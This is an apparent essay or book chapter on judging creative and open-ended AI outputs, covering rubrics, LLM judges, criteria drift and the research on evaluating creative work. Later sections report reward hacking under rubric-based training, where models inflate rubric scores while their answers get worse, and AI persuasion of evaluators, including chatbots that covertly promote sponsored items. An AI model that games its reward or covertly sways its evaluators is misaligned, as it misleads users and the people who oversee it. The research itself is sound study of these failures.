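Three professionals with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs; if each had independently chosen the trained model's story at that 70.5% rate, they would have agreed on only about 38%. Their kappa was 0.548, which Motwani and colleagues describe as moderate and consistent with earlier work on evaluating creative writing.

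These people took no part in the training, so their preference is good evidence that the model improved by standards other than its own and GPT-5.2's. But they compared the trained model with the untrained one and did not judge the stories that the untrained model had picked from its own attempts, so the 70.5% does not measure the generation-verification gap by human standards.

It is indirect evidence of such a gap. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their training, a small enough step raises average quality in proportion to the gap. The proof works for any quality function, including a human reader's. If the frozen judge's choices had been worse than random by the annotators' standards, we would expect training on them to make the stories worse by those standards too. However, the proof covers only a small step, and the experiment took 1,300 steps with changing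 criteria.

The annotators may also have agreed because the untrained model was weak, and they might disagree more about the work of stronger models. Even after training, Qwen3-4B's stories won only 40.0% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B's and 27.9% with Qwen3-14B's. But the trained model did not improve simply by writing fewer muddled plots. Of the seven questions annotators answered about each pair, the one about coherence had the smallest margin, at 61.5%.

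### Predicting which stories readers prefer

Readers' votes are a more direct test of automated judges. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. They paired stories that answered the same prompt but had clearly different numbers of upvotes. The more popular story had to be the one posted later, so that extra time to collect votes could not explain its lead. They also balanced the pairs for length, because longer stories tended to get more upvotes.

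On 2,480 test pairs, the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. Reward models trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%. Training a reward model to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%. But the best model in *Beyond Correctness* reasoned first, so it is unclear whether reasoning generally helps.

An upvote total resembles an "at least k accept" test because it counts the readers who liked a story enough to vote for it. A model that predicts the total has therefore learned readers' combined verdict rather than any one reader's taste. Fein and colleagues warn that people may upvote for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

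They then tried their reward model on new stories, which comes closer than the Qwen study to a best-of-N test with human readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 people compared these, they chose the story ranked best 57% of the time and the one ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting their choices. The reward model had therefore learned something that applied beyond Reddit. But the margin is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories, and the benefit over a single random story would probably be smaller. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable, since no single ranking can match readers who disagree.

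Newer general-purpose reward models still score lower on LitBench than the ones trained on Reddit votes. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six public reward models, which scored between 57% and 70%. The paper's own method, which teaches a model to write critiques covering the points human critics make, reached 66% with one base model and 70% with another. All of these models are fairly small, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

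LLM judges also have trouble with other creative tasks. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, the correlation between LLM judges' rankings and those of human panels was usually 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often changed the ranking. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that models given further training failed a basic check when asked which of two stories was more creative, although their base models had passed it. When the text was scrambled, some of them kept choosing the story in the same position.

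*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers the clearest comparison between a judge and individual readers. The researchers built the judge from several models, choosing the combination that best matched human ratings of an older set of stories (a correlation of 0.646). The judge and seven students then read 60 new pairs of stories, each with one story by a model trained to reason at length, such as GPT-5, and one by a model such as GPT-4o. The judge scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students preferred it only 55.2% of the time.

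The students also disagreed with each other, and any two of them made the same choice in just 53.8% of cases. Some of this may be noise, because they had to choose even when they had no preference. But how often they chose the reasoning model's story ranged from 36.7% of pairs for one student to 80.0% for another. Since the judge nearly always chose that story, it agreed with one student about 80% of the time and with another less than half the time.

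## How judging a work can create the standard

The tenants' advocate and the city planner had settled their weights before they saw a housing plan. Evaluators often start with much less settled, and work out what they want by looking at what they are offered. The checking argument requires a test fixed before anyone sees the outputs, and these evaluators don't have one yet.

### Criteria that change during grading

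In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers of language-model products set up automatic tests of a model's output. The model was meant to pull the names of people, companies and other entities out of tweets. A tool suggested criteria, participants gave outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool then searched for tests that matched their grades.

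Grading outputs changed the participants' criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Sometimes participants added a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't imagined. At other times they kept a criterion but changed what it meant. Two participants began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, and marked down any output that broke it. After seeing how the outputs varied, both wanted to change "every" to "most". Five of the nine participants changed their criteria in both ways.

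Evaluators need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. One participant, unsure how the model should treat names that appeared in hashtags, said "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Another gave some outputs a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The study was small and the sessions were short. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, and compare evaluators to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. They did not test this with longer sessions. But extracting names from tweets comes fairly close to having right answers, so it would be surprising if people's criteria for poems were steadier.

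### Old standards put into words

Someone who adds a criterion may not have changed their standard. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people to write criteria for a chatbot's answers, first after reading only the prompt and again after reading three answers to it. One dietitian read an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and added a rule against both. The dietitian would probably have objected to them earlier if someone had asked. If so, the standard was fixed all along but hard to state in full. The people who changed "every" to "most" did change their standard, since an output that failed at the start of the session could pass at the end.

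A less flattering explanation is that people anchor on whatever they happen to see. After reading the answers, all the groups wrote criteria that described features the answers already had, and so did five language models that Szymanski and colleagues gave the same task. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they read the answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards. One answer began by telling the user that a product was a poor choice, and a dietitian then required saying this "right away". Szymanski and colleagues compare such cases to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data, and ask how much of the drift is genuine.

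Everyone who worked on a prompt read the same three answers, so the data cannot show whether the evaluators already shared an unspoken standard or copied their criteria from the answers. Their criteria would converge in either case. A better experiment would show different answers to different groups. Criteria that came from the evaluators should then be similar across groups, while criteria that came from the answers should differ.

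Anchoring probably explains some of how judging a work can create the standard. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who graded AI answers over three rounds treated length and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were not credible. They also merged several criteria into a few overall impressions.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any output. This keeps the output from influencing the criteria but misses failures nobody anticipated, so they also recommend that experts review outputs afterwards if the budget allows. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to detect drift in LLM judges, which a provider may update without notice. The user keeps a fixed set of human-labeled items and mixes them with new ones. If the scores for the old items change, the judge has changed. Someone grading poems could do the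 same with ten poems they graded last month. They could then see whether their standard had changed, but not whether it had improved.

### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists have long argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people chose between a bet with a high chance of winning a little money and one with a smaller chance of winning more. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing and pricing produced opposite rankings, and it isn't obvious which ranking reflected the person's real preference.

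A similar reversal can happen when people judge things one at a time instead of side by side. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the first or $20 for the second, while people who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, whereas anyone can see that a cover is torn. A developer who asks judges to score stories one at a time may therefore be measuring a different standard from one who asks them to compare pairs.

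People can also defend verdicts they never gave. Before the 2010 Swedish election, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked voters to fill in a survey on political issues, secretly switched some of their answers, and asked them to explain the switched answers. The voters noticed at most 22% of the switches, and 92% accepted the altered overall score as their own.

Some economists, notably Charles Plott, reply that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback, and that preference reversals come from unfamiliar tasks. Ratings of faces fit this view. Hönekopp's judges gave similar ratings a week later, which is hard to explain if they were forming new preferences each time. People probably construct their preferences most when a thing is unfamiliar or sets one value against another, which is more true of an original poem or a new housing policy than of a face.

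### What the audience supplies

Even an evaluator with settled criteria has to do some work before having anything to apply them to. In *Art as Experience* (1934), the American philosopher John Dewey distinguishes the physical product, such as a canvas, from the work of art, which is what the product does in someone's experience. Visitors who follow a guide round a gallery may recognise a famous painting without perceiving it in his sense. Dewey writes that "to perceive, a beholder must create his own experience", and the beholder does this by selecting and relating the parts much as the artist did.

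R. G. Collingwood, in *The Principles of Art* (1938), holds that a tune exists in the composer's imagination and that the musicians' noises help listeners reconstruct it in theirs. He compares this to a scientific lecture, which nobody follows just by hearing the words. He also thinks artists lack a fixed target. A carpenter can know what a table will be like before making it, but a poet finds out which emotion the poem expresses only by writing it. If so, the producer has no R to aim at either.

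These accounts imply that judging takes effort, and that an inattentive reader is judging something less than the full poem, but not that judging takes as much effort as making. A listener can follow a fugue in five minutes because the composer has already found the notes. Most readers take a few weeks to read *War and Peace*, which Tolstoy took about six years to write.

Kendall Walton's essay *Categories of Art* (1970) raises a harder problem for judging a work by inspecting it. He imagines a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", which all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but are moulded into different reliefs, like landscapes. People in that society would take the shapes of Picasso's picture for granted and notice its flatness, whereas we do the reverse. The picture looks violent and dynamic to us, but to them it might look cold, or even serene.

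Walton does not conclude that all these responses are equally good. He argues that some categories are the correct ones for a work, and that it counts in a category's favour if:

- the work has many of the features that are standard for the category
- the work is better or more interesting when people see it in that category
- the artist meant people to see it that way
- the artist's society already recognised the category

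The last two considerations make *Guernica* a painting rather than an unusually flat guernica. Verdicts on it can then be right or wrong, but the test depends on the work's history as well as the canvas, so we could write it as R(x, y, h), where h is that history. Checkers can look up much of the history, but to apply the second consideration, they must judge how good the work is in each category before they know which test to use. The first critics of a new genre have even less to go on, because their society has no established category for it.

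### The same work under another label

Labels can change how people judge a work even when the work itself stays the same. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-generated paintings, randomly labelling each one as made by a person or an AI. People liked the paintings labelled as human-made more and rated them higher for beauty, profundity and worth. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found a similar effect for creative writing. Across 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people, telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings by about 6% on average.

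Hume would probably call this prejudice. But Walton's theory allows that a painting is profound partly because of what somebody meant by it, which would give people who think nobody meant anything a reason to rate it lower. Every painting in Bellaiche's experiment was AI-made, so on that reading the mistaken judges were those who gave the higher ratings. Examining the images cannot settle whether authorship should count, and whoever decides whether to show the label is choosing between a test that counts authorship and one that doesn't.

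Authorship seems to matter less when people read arguments. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as drug importation. Support for the policies moved by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The shift was about the same whether the arguments were labeled as written by an AI system, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled, although more than 90% of those who saw a label believed it.

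### Songs with a download count

Other people's verdicts can also affect how well a work does. In the Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, more than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the band and song names. The rest, divided into eight separate "worlds", also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

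Showing listeners download counts made the popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would become popular. "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th among listeners who saw no counts, but first in one of the eight groups that saw them and 40th in another. The best songs, as judged by the listeners who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

A reanalysis by Coco Krumme and colleagues (2012) suggests that popularity did little to change what people liked. The counts affected which songs people tried, but had little effect on whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Luck therefore decided much of which songs became popular, even though listeners still judged each song mostly on its own merits. This is a reason to be cautious about reward models that learn from public votes, like the ones trained on Reddit stories, because a vote total partly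 reflects which stories attracted readers early on.

An earlier score may influence LLM judges, even though they do not choose what to read. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), researchers had judges grade the same answers with and without an earlier score, picked at random from below the pass mark. The paper concludes that such scores compromise the judges' independence.

### Judges that write their own criteria

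Some AI judges write criteria for each task before they score anything. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), Zijun Liu and colleagues, working with the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a generative reward model, which writes its assessment in words. The model first lists principles suited to the question and answers, often with weights, then criticises each answer and scores it. It might list imagery and originality for a poem, or accuracy and caution for a medical question.

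Training limits the model's freedom to choose principles. The model earns a reward when its scores pick out the answer already labelled as better, so it learns to write principles that lead to verdicts someone has already given. When Liu and colleagues tested untrained models, the models' own principles barely helped. Principles did help once the researchers kept only those that had led to the labelled verdict.

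Stated criteria don't always control the score either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for judging 1,000 medical conversations, so a judge who followed them should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases involving the model Gemma and 32.2% of those involving Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that different models also write different criteria for the same work, though each model is fairly consistent with itself.

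In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for grading criteria by comparing attempts at a task. Suppose someone asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt enters formulas, and another pastes in the correct numbers. A rubric that checks only whether the totals are right scores the two equally. By comparing them, the system finds that only the formulas will update when the data change, and it adds a criterion for this. It also rewrites criteria that good attempts fail or that a judge cannot decide from the evidence, and then grades the attempts again.

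On 259 spreadsheet tasks, RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet. This is weak evidence for learning from differences, because RubricCraft built these rubrics from a single model's attempts and had information from the reference solution that the plain rubrics lacked. Repairing rubrics based on a single attempt made no difference to the grading.

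A more relevant test used attempts by three families of models. AI agents audited 19 of the resulting repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse. In 11 of the 19 tasks, the benchmark's reference solution turned out to be wrong, so the attempts had helped to correct the official standard. But some of the harmful repairs accepted a mistake that all three models had made, which comparing their attempts could not have exposed.

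The method would be harder to apply to poetry. A judge comparing two poems may notice that only one rhymes without learning which is better. With the spreadsheet, the judge can decide based on the purpose of the request, because people who ask for totals nearly always want them to stay correct.

### Judging what one could not make

Judging a work can still be easier than making it, even when the critic has to work out the standard. Samuel Johnson said, "You may abuse a tragedy, though you cannot write one," just as you may scold a carpenter for a bad table though you cannot make one. A critic may need a week to work out what matters in a new kind of novel, but that is far less time than the novelist spent writing it.

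A verdict becomes harder to interpret when the evaluator's test depends on which works they have seen. Two readers with the same taste may end up with different tests because they saw different works, and their disagreement would look just like a difference in taste. The producer also supplies some of the works that shape the test, along with any explanation that comes with them. A producer whose work fails can therefore improve the work or try to change the test.

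Suppose the backer of housing plan Y wants the tenants' advocate to accept it. The advocate gives affordability now a weight of 0.6 and later supply a weight of 0.2, and scores Y at 4.4, well short of the pass mark of 6. If the backer persuades the advocate to move an amount t of weight from affordability to supply, Y's score becomes

3(0.6 − t) + 9(0.2 + t) + 4(0.2) = 4.4 + 6t

Plan Y passes once t reaches about 0.27, though nobody has changed the plans or corrected a forecast. The same shift lowers the score of plan X, which the advocate used to favour, from 7.4 to about 5.5, so X now fails.

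Changing someone's standard can be legitimate. Wordsworth wrote in 1815 that an original author has the task of "creating the taste by which he is to be enjoyed", and Gallie's wavering supporter had good reason to change sides after a brilliant performance. The backer of plan Y might have pointed out something true about rents in ten years' time that the advocate had never considered. But a misleading argument can lead to a pass just as a good one can.

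### Persuading the evaluator

Recent AI systems are very good at changing people's minds about policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised agreement by about 13 points out of 100. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, although they had helped choose the topics and prepared in advance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

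The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

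In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but these conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is little time to inspect 37 claims.

Everyday use of chatbots looks much less dangerous. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to chatbots for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*,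 likewise finds no evidence that the large effects measured in experiments occur outside them.

These results are more compatible than they first seem. Both experiments found that one openly persuasive conversation has a large effect. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, and most voters never receive most political messages.

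An evaluator usually does receive the message, because reading the producer's case is part of the job. An official assessing a proposal, or a researcher assessing an AI system's safety plan, is closer to the participants who had the open conversation than to those with the quiet chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the persuasion of human auditors as a risk, but their participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Professional evaluators may know more and be harder to persuade. In the same experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

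The same pressure may affect taste. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book through ordinary search or with help from a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. A randomly selected fifth of the titles were sponsored. People who used search picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot promoted the sponsored books while hiding its intent, people picked one 40.7% of the time. More than half of the people who knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain books still chose a sponsored one. People chose before reading, so the experiment did not test whether they would have judged the books differently afterwards.

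Warnings about a chatbot's intent or bias help a little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a simple label did little. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct one of their misconceptions about economic policy. The warning cut ChatGPT's influence by 28%, and so protected a false belief. Warnings make people more suspicious of good and bad arguments alike, so they cannot help an evaluator decide which changes of mind to keep.

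*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI's influence against deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue at length before voting. This gives policy views a point of comparison that poems lack, but only if one already trusts how deliberation changes people's opinions.

Evaluators can at least wait to see whether an effect lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the tenants' advocate's effect faded similarly, most of the enthusiasm for plan Y would be gone within a year, but the city might already have started building by then.

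## Written rubrics and what they leave out

Evaluators who worry that a producer will persuade them can write down their criteria before they see the work. Teachers have long marked essays this way, and AI developers now use rubrics to train models on tasks that have no answer key. A rubric gives people a fixed test even when they disagree about what good work is. But somebody has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts, and a rubric covers only the qualities that person can put into words.

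### How a rubric trains a model

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small model on questions about medicine and science. Experts can write the criteria, but in this study larger models wrote most of them. For each question, a larger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria specific to that question. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Pitfalls are worded positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

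The model in training then wrote 16 answers to the question, and an LLM judge decided whether each answer met each criterion. For a question x and an answer y, the reward is

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁(x, y) + w₂c₂(x, y) + … + wₖcₖ(x, y)) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ(x, y) is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns. If the only criterion is that the answer matches an answer key, this is the ordinary reward for a maths problem.

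Finally, the training algorithm compares the 16 rewards:

advantage = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Only differences within the group of 16 answers count, so a criterion that they all meet, or all fail, has no effect.

### Two memos and one rubric

Suppose a city wants a model to write memos about a plan to limit rent increases, and scores two of them with this invented rubric:

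| Criterion | Label | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates how rents will change in two years | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Estimates how many homes builders will add in ten years | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| States the cost to the city | Important | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Fits on two pages | Optional | 0.3 | No | No |
| Avoids presenting forecasts as certain | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

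Memo A earns 2.6 of the 3.6 points, or 0.72, and memo B earns 2.3, or 0.64. If these were the only two memos in the group, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and training would make memos like A more likely.

The city planner might object that the number of new homes is the essential question. Swapping the labels on the first two criteria gives B 0.72 and A 0.64, and training then pushes the model the other way. The judge has made no mistake in either case. The planner and the tenants' advocate agree about what each memo contains, but they would label the criteria differently because they disagree about housing. The weights would stop affecting the ranking only if one memo met every criterion the other met.

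Splitting a criterion can also reverse the ranking, even if no label changes. Suppose the planner splits the second criterion into how many homes builders will add and where they will add them, and labels both important. If memo B covers both, it scores 3.0 of 4.3 points, or 0.70, while A falls to 0.60. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, warn that duplicated criteria gain weight this way and that omitted ones get no direct reward. To limit both problems, they have a model propose 15 to 20 criteria for each writing task and then merge them into 5 to 8.

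A rubric is an installed predicate, like cost-benefit analysis: anyone can recheck the sum, but the sum can't show that the weights were right.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This produced better models overall than adding up the points. But the judge still has to weigh the criteria against one another, and nobody can see how it does so.

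### Where rubrics helped

Rubrics worked much better than asking a judge for a rating in an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, who trained models on about 3,500 health conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when the judge used in training rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. It scored 34.8% when the judge used rubrics written by physicians, and 35.9% when a language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers. When the language model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%, about the same as with a judge that had a reference answer but no rubric (31.7%). Some of the benefit therefore came from having a good answer to refer to, which isn't available for a new poem.

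GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in training and also graded the main tests, which use rubrics too, so some of the improvement may be skill at satisfying rubrics. Rubric training also helped on a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, but there it beat training with simple ratings by up to 7%, compared with up to 31% on the health test.

According to *Medmarks* (2026), the health conversations come from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 with rubrics written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. HealthBench is a good test of how far written criteria produce agreement among experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians on whether a response met one of 34 agreed criteria. Physicians who judged the same response on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They passed responses 77% of the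 time, so two physicians passing responses at random at that rate would disagree in 35% of cases. That makes kappa a little under 0.4, about the same as for the NeurIPS committees, which had no such list of yes-or-no questions.

Most of this disagreement has no known cause. Differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion they were applying explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was noise. Physicians disagreed more when a conversation lacked relevant context, but not when the medicine was uncertain. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in how much they disagreed.

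In *ClinConsensus* (2026), agreement also depended on which model had written the answers. Two groups of physicians marked the same answers in Chinese. They had low agreement on about 6% of cases for the three models with the most agreement, but on more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

Language models can apply such criteria about as consistently as physicians do. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, agreed with physicians roughly as well as physicians agreed with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, compared newer models with a reference set of physicians' verdicts. The models scored between 0.80 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, while physicians scored 0.76 against each other. These scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that how the model applies a medical rubric need not be the main weakness.

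Rubrics have also raised scores for writing. Zhao and colleagues trained two small models on tasks such as reports, adverts and fiction, and showed them the rubric before they wrote. On the WritingBench benchmark, the smaller model's score rose from 0.68 to 0.86, and from 0.64 to 0.84 on literature and art. WritingBench uses criteria written by a model for each request, so the results show that the models became much better at satisfying written criteria, but are weaker evidence that people would enjoy the stories more.

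### Higher scores and worse answers

Training against a rubric can raise the score while making the answers worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways this happens.

The judge may give an answer credit it doesn't deserve. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models check the verdicts. With the weak judge, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Often the judge credited a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part, or inferred a claim that the answer never made.

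A stronger judge helps only partly when the rubric leaves something out. Training with the strong judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality. The three checkers compared medical answers from the original model and the model trained with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

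Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happens because rubrics mostly reward including things. In the rubrics they studied, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% to criteria about being correct or avoiding something. An expert can list the facts a good answer should mention, but can't list every way in which an answer might be misleading or tedious.

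*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. In the city's rubric, a memo that omits rents loses 1.0 point but can regain it by estimating the number of new homes (0.7) and fitting on two pages (0.3). A model in training will tend to collect whichever points are easiest. When the researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, its score on detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for getting the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

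The researchers then changed one thing at a time. Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped, with a score of 27.1. Grouping the same criteria, so that a group earned points only if the answer met all of them, raised the score to 34.9. Having the judge consider the whole list at once raised it to 36.7, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' better results with a single rating. But these two changes recovered only 32% to 38% of the loss, so adding up the points is probably not the whole problem. Missing criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues propose, may explain much of the rest.

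Writing was an exception. Training raised scores on the separate criteria by 16.0 points in writing, while the same kind of training lowered them by 28.9 in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue. Two judges working without a rubric also preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers don't know why. The result is encouraging for creative work, but all the judges were language models.

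Several methods reduce the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some parts of a rubric score can fall while the total rises. They compare answers separately on each part, and they use overall judgments of which answer is better to look for missing criteria.

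To find out that a rubric has missed something, researchers need a judgment that doesn't depend on it. Xia and colleagues used overall preferences, and Mahmoud and colleagues used judges without a rubric. Most people would accept physicians' judgment of medical advice, but people disagree about whose judgment should show that a rubric for a poem or a rent policy is incomplete.

### What trained models predict and criteria do not

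Rubric writers can add a missing criterion only if they can put it into words. Evaluators often discover criteria while grading, so a second draft of a rubric may be better than the first, but some qualities may still be missing after many revisions. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's shared preferences written criteria can capture.

Spangher and colleagues' dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They collected decisions that people had already made, such as which papers won prizes, which press releases journalists wrote about and how many upvotes a joke received, rather than asking people for new ratings. About 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, and the rest are totals of votes, likes and similar reactions.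 They used these judgments to build 42 tasks, each of which is to predict which texts people favoured.

They compared three kinds of predictor:

- Programs check things that code can measure, such as whether software passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs.
- Programs and rubrics together also use criteria that an LLM judge scores, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud.
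- A trained model learns directly from the texts and the decisions, and can also see the scores on the criteria.

They measured each predictor by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture is then

(AUC of programs and rubrics − 0.5) / (AUC of trained model − 0.5)

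The articulability gap is the share of the trained model's performance above 0.5 that the written criteria don't capture. For upvotes on Reddit stories, programs and rubrics reached 0.665 and the trained model reached 0.792. The criteria therefore captured 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%, and the gap was 43%.

A gap like this could just mean that the rubric was poor, so Spangher and colleagues tried to improve it by searching for criteria in four ways and drawing on more than 53,000 that people had written. For the Reddit stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that further searching would raise it only to 0.668. On two other tasks, combining seven different judges added no more than 0.005.

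They also looked for features that helped the trained model without reflecting quality, such as the time of day when someone posted. Correcting for these lowered its AUC on the stories from 0.79 towards 0.73, so their estimate of the gap for this task, 34% to 43%, depends partly on this correction.

### Gaps by field

Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The share varied between tasks within a field, with criteria missing up to 28% of the predictable preference in some coding tasks and up to 26% in mathematics.

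Programs alone captured 13% to 80%. Even in mathematics, correctness checks barely predicted which answer the asker would accept (an AUC of at most 0.55). Criteria such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" did better, at about 0.65.

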